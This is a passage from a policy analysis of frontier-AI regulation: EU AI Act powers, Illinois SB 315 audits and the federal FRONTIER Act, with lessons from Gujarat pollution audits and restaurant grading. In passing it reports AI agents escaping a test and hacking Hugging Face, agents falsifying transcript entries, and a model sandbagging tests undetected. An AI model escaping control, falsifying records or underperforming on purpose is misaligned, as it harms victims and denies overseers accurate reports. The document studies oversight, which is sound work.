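Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the full assessment. The second applies if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is stricter than SB 53, which does not require outside testing. But the developer still chooses the evaluator, and developers could use the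 second exception as an excuse while qualified evaluators are scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly use it now that METR works with both.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm and runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The law firm BCLP notes that the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer has ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

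The five-day deadline might have mattered in the Hugging Face case. If the server compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July counted as a serious breach, a report would have been due around 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 would have allowed until 20 July. Even under the five-day deadline, an official would have had only about a day to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to keep its tests off. It is also unclear whether a developer's loss of control over its own server, during a test of an unreleased model, counts as a serious breach under the code.

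The code also covers decisions inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must state in its framework who oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. These people must have enough staff, money, computing power and information. Clearly assigned responsibility might have helped OpenAI act on the warning of 27 June, but a developer can name the right people and still leave them uninformed.

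### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to begin by asking for documents and information. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, or the Commission to appoint independent experts, if the answers are insufficient or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and up to "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were looking at. That could stop the developer from learning which weakness they had found and preparing an answer, or from training its next model on their test questions. None of the four outside assessors at OpenAI has access this broad.

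*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer promises its own remedy during talks, the Commission can make that promise binding, so the developer could not drop it the way Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

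In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the act, based on evidence that looks sufficient unless the developer rebuts it.

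A developer that breaks the rules, supplies misleading information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million, or about 11 days' turnover, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

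### What it has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' hacking incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet compel either company to say more.

The European Commission first used its new powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and the other covered copyright and training data.

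Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the security questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq puts the copyright group at more than 30. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation.

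In October it turned to the hacking incidents. The two companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Each company received two requests, and the Commission had their replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

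On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine or restricted a model. It has therefore shown that it can get answers, but not yet that it can change what a developer does.

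### How a regulator changes the response

With voluntary scrutiny, the response term r in the model of detection and response is roughly the chance that the developer acts on a finding, here called v. A regulator adds a second chance. If g is the chance that it steps in effectively when the developer does not, then

r = v + (1 − v) × g

In the earlier example, scrutiny left a risk of 7%. If the regulator intervenes effectively in 40% of the cases the developer ignores, r rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the risk falls to 5.8%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a regulator can help without acting every time.

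The threat of withdrawal may matter more than withdrawal itself. A developer that expects the Commission to withdraw its model has less to gain from ignoring a warning, so v should rise as well. If v rose to 0.7, the risk would fall to about 5.1%. The Commission's access may also improve detection (d). If d stayed at 0.6, even a perfect response would leave a risk of 4%.

Interim measures help most with a danger that grows after release, such as a model that turns out to be useful for cyberattacks once it is widely available, and much less with an agent that escapes from a test. The Hugging Face attack lasted three days, whereas 18 weeks passed between OpenAI's public admission and the replies of 24 November. The Commission's powers began only 12 days into that period, but the delay still suggests that g is close to zero for fast incidents unless the developer reports warning signs early.

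Politics may also lower g. Bloomberg notes that proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of targeting American companies. A developer that doubts the Commission will use its powers has less reason to act in advance.

### Staff and expertise

Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If all 40 dealt only with the ten or so leading developers, each developer would get about four people, fewer than the six METR employees at Anthropic. The safety staff also have other work, such as writing guidance.

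The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and the difficulty of monitoring models. The European Commission's list of members includes Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. People with this expertise have often had contact with developers. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, but these do not automatically disqualify the expert. There are so few specialists that automatic exclusion might leave nobody able to do the work.

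A small staff limits the Commission less if it can choose well what to investigate. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models. An OpenAI employee who would need the company's permission to speak to an outside assessor could go to the AI Office instead.

### Acceptance criteria written by the developers

Signatories to the code must set measurable risk levels and justify them, but the code does not limit how much risk they may accept. A developer could therefore choose a lenient limit, stay within it and report that its model is acceptable. SB 53 has the same weakness. However, the AI Office can question the limit, ask for the evidence behind it and test the model, while California's attorney general can mainly ask whether the company did what it said it would do.

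That advantage is smaller than it looks while the science is missing. An official who rejects a developer's criterion needs a reason that would stand up in court, and specialists have no agreed standard to offer. An interim order also requires an apparent breach of the act, which is harder to show if the developer has followed a procedure it was free to design. The Commission's strongest cases will probably concern missing tests, withheld facts or broken promises. It would have more trouble acting against a developer that had complied fully with the code but still had a dangerous model.

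### Duties tied to the EU market

The act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developers are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It may therefore not cover the unreleased research model that led the Hugging Face attack. The act also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). Lawyers told Euronews that this exclusion put the companies' tests beyond the Commission's reach.

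The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and that it would make little sense to require a risk assessment before release but ignore everything that happens before then. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could answer that because it intended a closed test, the agents' escape did not make it a real-world one. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

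This argument is more convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the attack, than for the research model. If the courts accept it only for models on the market, a developer could keep its most dangerous system in-house and owe the EU very little information about it. Even if they accept it fully, withdrawing a model from sale in Europe would not switch off a copy running in California. If half of the risk in the example above came from internal use, and the regulator couldn't affect that half, the remaining risk would be 6.4% instead of 5.8%.

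### Little for the public to read

Confidential reporting answers much of the objection about trade secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the AI Office's work. A signatory must publish summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The Commission did not name the recipients when it announced its August requests.

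A European group that saw only summaries might miss a discrepancy like the one the Midas Project alleged in California. If the AI Office then let a model stay on the market, the public couldn't tell whether officials had found the evidence convincing, disagreed among themselves or not yet read the report.

The Commission could publish more without revealing secrets. In formal proceedings, it can already require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a short public description of each passage the company removes. If the Commission did the same for model reports, and announced when it had finished reviewing each one, readers would at least know what kind of evidence existed and whether the Commission had examined it.

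## Illinois SB 315: compulsory independent audits

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, and the EU relies on its own officials to check what developers submit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls Illinois the first state to mandate independent audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the state House 110 to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

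### The yearly audit

SB 315 closely tracks SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. It uses the same revenue and computing thresholds and requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. But it keeps California's narrow definition of an incident, so it is just as doubtful whether a breach like the one at Hugging Face would count.

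The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Compliance with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk, redactions and truthful statements |
| Competence | The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
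| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Report | Whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, an assessment of internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days after the developer receives the report |
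| Penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

The auditor's right to see unredacted documents fills a gap in SB 53, which assigns nobody to routinely compare redacted documents with the originals. But SB 315 mentions only "materials" and gives the auditor no express right to interview employees or run a model. A developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking.

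The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act does not define "financial interest", though Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would plausibly count as one. METR's free use of developers' models is harder to classify.

The developer also makes the redactions. METR can publicly object to Anthropic's redactions, but the act gives auditors no stated right to do the same. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may ask for the report, but the act entitles them only to a redacted copy. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because another clause exempts any in their possession from freedom of information requests.

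Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and even the higher maximum is small beside a leading developer's revenue.

### Compliance or safety

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the law's significant new requirement. The auditor mainly verifies compliance. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if it scores above 20%. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test, that the model scored 15%, and that the right person approved the release. The act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether a model that scores 15% is safe, or whether the test measures the danger.

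The audit gets closer to actual safety partly because it covers the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer publicly calls a risk very low while its own staff think the evidence is too weak to tell, the auditor can report an apparent violation, although the developer may argue that it spoke reasonably and in good faith.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. A good assessment of OpenAI before July 2026 might have found that on-call staff had no clear rule on whom to tell when a model misbehaved. The framework has to cover internal use, so this part of the audit can include models that a developer never releases.

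Even so, the audit tests compliance, and the auditor does not have to conclude that a model is safe enough to use. Promising little makes it easier for a developer to get a clean report, just as it makes it easier to obey SB 53.

An audit could still have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI claimed it had always intended a narrow reading of its framework. An auditor could have checked the company's internal records for evidence that it had adopted this reading before the release. A court might still have had to decide what the published words meant, but it would have known whether OpenAI's explanation was true.

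### New York, California and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same model of published frameworks and incident reports. WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the New York act requires one independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that neither New York nor California law has an audit requirement like Illinois's. Latham & Watkins is more likely to be right, since Levi and colleagues also treat compulsory audits as new in Illinois.

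Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 dealt with those who audit or certify AI. AB 1405 proposed a public registry of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Its original version would also have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits, so a mistaken certificate would have weakened the legal claim of anyone the model injured. According to Latham & Watkins, neither bill had made audits compulsory in California by July 2026.

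Like SB 315, the federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit. But it defines large developers partly by spending, with thresholds of at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years and more than $50 million in revenue. It would therefore cover some well-funded companies whose revenue is too low for the state laws to treat them as large.

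Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this organisation would have access to unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for renewable 90-day periods on a full finding. Such an order would raise the chance of a response (r in the earlier calculation), which SB 315 raises only through modest fines and publicity.

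The verifier would judge safety itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. One verifier might estimate 1% and approve the model, while another estimates 10% and rejects it, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which estimate is right.

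Under the bill, applicants for a licence would propose their own methods, which the Commerce Department would have to find adequate. The department could therefore reject poor methods, but the bill doesn't supply good ones. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is an easier improvement to make. It includes any loss of control over a frontier model, without SB 53's requirement of death or injury, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach.

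As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing their own substantive duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. She had not released the new text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

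Earlier federal attempts to override state laws had not succeeded either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. The department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list of laws to target had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

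Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes anything that could hinder the industry. SB 315 allows a developer to comply by following a federal rule instead, if Illinois officials designate one with equivalent or stricter audits.

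### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness and recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; a starting point for frontier AI generally |
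| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions, across all relevant systems and procedures | More confident findings, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception by the company | That no materially significant deception has occurred | Not yet feasible |

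A higher-level audit will usually take longer, because the auditor has to test statements they would accept in a lower-level audit. A single visit is also not enough, since a finding about a model may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic reviews of things that change slowly (such as management), new reviews after a release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of what changes fastest.

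The assurance levels grade confidence in an audit's findings, not safety, so an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer had followed a bad framework.

An ordinary pre-release test reaches AAL-1 at best. The tester examines one model and depends on the developer to supply the right version and describe it accurately. A test done with only the access any customer has may not reach even that level.

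METR's embedded team at Anthropic probably comes close to AAL-2, because it can examine internal systems, talk to staff and study how the company makes decisions. It can't go much higher while Anthropic withholds some information and can end the arrangement. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is closer to AAL-1, since it covers only a few models and selected tests. Apollo Research falls between the two because it has access to code, data and training checkpoints, but only for one question. An audit under SB 315 could reach AAL-2 if auditors and courts interpret "reasonably necessary" access broadly.

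To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the company's records are genuine and complete. In the Hugging Face case, the first set of transcripts was incomplete, and agents had falsified some entries. A developer acting in good faith could therefore give its auditor records that its own models had falsified. GPT-6 Astra can also underperform on tests without being detected, which makes deception harder to rule out.

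An auditor would also have to be sure that the company had no undisclosed model or training run, which would require a trustworthy account of how it had used all its computing power. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet organisationally feasible either, and call for research and early trials.

Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which might gain work or influence if audits became compulsory. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, campaigns for compulsory audits. These interests are a reason for caution about the paper's optimistic view that the number of auditors can grow quickly. There is less reason to doubt its account of what auditors cannot yet do, since that account doesn't serve those interests.

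### Auditing without a standard

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against written accounting rules. No comparable rules exist for how much danger from an AI model is acceptable or which safeguards are sufficient. TechNet, a technology industry group, told Illinois legislators that the bill would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

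SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards can cover how to gather evidence and handle conflicts of interest, but not whether a sandbox is strong enough to contain a model that tries to escape. If auditors decide that for themselves, developers can look for the most lenient one. Legislators could write a standard instead, but if they do so before the science is ready, they may require tests that a dangerous model can pass.

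TechNet's argument is weaker against SB 315 than against the FRONTIER Act, because under SB 315 auditors mostly check whether a company has kept its own promises. But SB 315 avoids much of the problem only because its audits cover fewer questions about safety. The more auditors limit themselves to questions with agreed answers, the less the public can learn about the danger from a favourable result.

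Auditors can still establish many useful facts without agreeing on how safe is safe enough. They can check whether a published score matches the internal one, whether the developer tested the version it released, and whether the number of incidents it reported matches the number in its records. They can also find out who overruled a warning and what that person knew. Computer security is more mature than AI safety testing, so auditors can use established methods to check who can copy a model's weights.

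How much this helps depends on why models turn out to be dangerous. Let s be the share of dangerous defects that come from broken rules, false statements or ignored warnings, and suppose the rest come from missing science. If an audit finds 80% of the first group and none of the second, then

d = 0.8 × s

If s is one half, d is 0.4. With the same initial risk of 10% as before and a 50% chance that someone acts on a finding, the audit lowers the risk to 8%. If s is only one quarter, the risk falls to 9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of s. But even a reduction of one percentage point is worth having, since an audit costs little compared with training a frontier model.

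### The shortage of auditors and the danger of a clean report

Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, told CBS News that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the audits. Accounting firms employ many people who can trace a decision through company records, but fewer who can tell whether a test drew out a model's full abilities. SB 315 lets them contract with such specialists, and the delay until 2028 gives both kinds of firm time to prepare.

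If ten developers each needed a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, the audits would occupy 60 people. That is a large number for this field, though small for an accounting firm, and embedded evaluations and the EU's investigations would compete for the same specialists. A small firm with only one or two possible clients also has more to lose by offending one.

Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. SB 315 creates neither, so an incompetent auditor could keep working as long as developers kept hiring it and could argue that it met the act's loose test of competence.

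A poor audit may do more harm than no audit if people trust it. A developer that breaks three of 40 demanding promises gets a report that lists three deviations, while a developer that keeps ten vague promises gets a clean report. A hospital might choose the second developer's model because of the clean report, even though that developer probably takes less care. This false reassurance could cancel the benefit of the audit.

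SB 315 reduces this danger slightly by requiring the auditor to describe the methods and evidence. It would reduce the danger more if the auditor also had to state on the first page of each report that it had checked compliance and had not certified the model as safe. The report should also include its assurance level. It should have an expiry date too, because an annual report may otherwise reassure people about models that the developer has already replaced.

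## Pollution audits and hygiene grades: evidence from other industries

Illinois will let each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have done the same since 1996, and economists have tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. Their experiment is probably the best evidence on whether better incentives make auditors more honest and companies less harmful. The evidence on publishing information alone, from restaurant grades and a public register of toxic chemicals, is weaker.

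### The auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory audits because government inspections had failed to enforce the state's pollution limits. A plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who filed a false report could lose their certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

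*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
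|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at whatever price it could get | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor's work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which measured 20% of the readings again on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well the readings matched the re-checks |

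To find out how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

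The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that were not their clients. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

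About six months after the last audit, pollution was also lower at plants in the new system than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

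This result is less secure than the one on honesty. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them, because other samples from the same plants were also very high. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely. Moderately dirty plants had little to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

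The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. They doubt that some would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would still win business even with occasional re-checks, and an auditor whom nobody checked could take higher pay without reporting more accurately. A government that copied only the central fund therefore couldn't count on the same results. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own, because reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began in the second year. But it began for all of them at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

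The same team also tested whether the regulator's own inspectors could achieve more by visiting more often (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations, the team estimated that inspections the regulator chose would cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

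That finding is evidence against relying on a fixed schedule of audits for AI developers. It suggests that a small office should concentrate on the companies and projects where it has reason to expect trouble. Gujarat's regulator could do this despite having poor information about pollution. An AI regulator would need reports of near misses to choose its targets well, and SB 53's narrow definition of an incident excludes most near misses.

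### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced restaurant window cards showing the grade from the latest hygiene inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

The study became a standard example of successful disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades, and that someone cited the finding on illness in 61% of the policy debates they identified. Yet nobody re-examined the finding for nearly 15 years.

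Jin and Leslie had compared the change in illness in Los Angeles between 1995 and 1999 with the change in the rest of California. Their method assumes that without the grades, illness would have followed the same trend in both places. Ho and colleagues collected hospital records going back to 1983 and salmonella reports going back to 1964, and found that the assumption was wrong. A few years before the grades, one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California but largely missed Northern California, and it was fading when the grades were introduced.

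Orange County, next to Los Angeles, suffered the same outbreak but did not introduce grades. These are the reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the other counties of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found about the same drop in illness. They then found that the statistical model wrongly assumed a single trend for food-borne illness and other digestive disorders outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. Once they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the effect of the grades disappeared.

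Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained in a reply that hospital admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and Northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the grades might have had effects beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data removes the effect even in the comparison with central and Northern California.

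The critics have the better case. In 1998 salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, where one would expect any effect of the grades to be weaker. In both places, the decline had begun before any restaurant posted a card.

A more likely cause is the salmonella testing and vaccination that egg producers adopted after investigators traced much of the outbreak to contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Ho and colleagues think these measures probably played a substantial part in the decline. If so, the best-known health benefit attributed to disclosure came largely from a technical remedy.

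This evidence doesn't prove that the grades had no effect on health. In a working paper, Ho and colleagues caution that even sounder methods could miss a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. Los Angeles had about 213 salmonella admissions a year. AI catastrophes will, by any estimate, be far rarer, so counting them can't show soon enough whether a disclosure law is working. Legislators would have to judge the law by near misses and changes in developers' behavior.

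Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on how customers respond to inspection scores, but other research supports the view that they do respond. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that showing hygiene scores on the site reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another.

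However, higher scores may not mean cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project cites some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient over time. It also cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Phillip Leslie himself warned against applying the lesson everywhere. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that if health insurers were graded, they might change their behaviour to get the best grade even where the criteria were not ideal. AI developers could do the same with a published safety test.

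### The Toxics Release Inventory

American factories must report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Reported air emissions have fallen a great deal, but the factories supply the figures themselves, so the fall may not mean that disclosure reduced pollution.

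In 2006 researchers compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. The large drops that companies reported did not always match the drops at the monitors. The researchers also looked for signs of inaccurate figures using Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit n is

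log₁₀(1 + 1/n)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in companies' pollution reports should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make up numbers seldom reproduce this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow it, which suggests that the companies' estimates were inaccurate. The mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied, because rounding and rough guesses can also disturb the pattern.

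*Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) later applied Benford's law to the inventory, with more favorable results. But Benford's law can't detect every kind of false report. If every factory halved its true figures, the first digits would still fit the law, and only an independent measurement would reveal the deception.

Mistakes in disclosed data can also exaggerate the danger. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, sent a reporter to Portland because public data showed dangerous emissions of cancer-causing chemicals there, but the emissions turned out not to be real. Anyone could have read the figures on the EPA's website, yet they had led to no public outcry or enforcement. This suggests that publishing the figures would have protected nobody even if they had been right.

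California similarly relies on self-reporting, since developers decide which events to report as critical safety incidents. For pollution, the EPA can at least place a monitor beside the factory. When an AI agent escapes from a test, the nearest equivalent is the victim's security team. Hugging Face's team noticed the breach there, but the team for Australia's Medicare portal apparently did not notice the one it suffered.

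### The conditions for changing conduct

Gujarat's reform had four advantages: auditors could measure the harm, other people could check their measurements, the regulator could punish polluters, and the plants had ways to pollute less. Three cases can't prove that all four are necessary, but each case makes it easier to see what would happen if legislators applied the same methods to frontier AI.

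AI behaviour is much harder to measure than pollution. Two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar results, but the rate of unauthorised attacks that AISI measured for GPT-6 Astra might change a great deal with a different prompt or a more realistic simulation. A plant in Gujarat could mislead auditors by running its boiler more gently on the day of a visit, because auditors arranged their visits in advance. Unannounced visits solve that problem for factories, where only the staff can react to an inspection, but a model might itself recognise a test, however secretly the tester arranged it.

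Auditors can measure precautions more easily than harm, such as how quickly a developer's staff answer an alert or what share of internal model use they monitor. But like a restaurant's hygiene score, these figures can improve without any reduction in harm.

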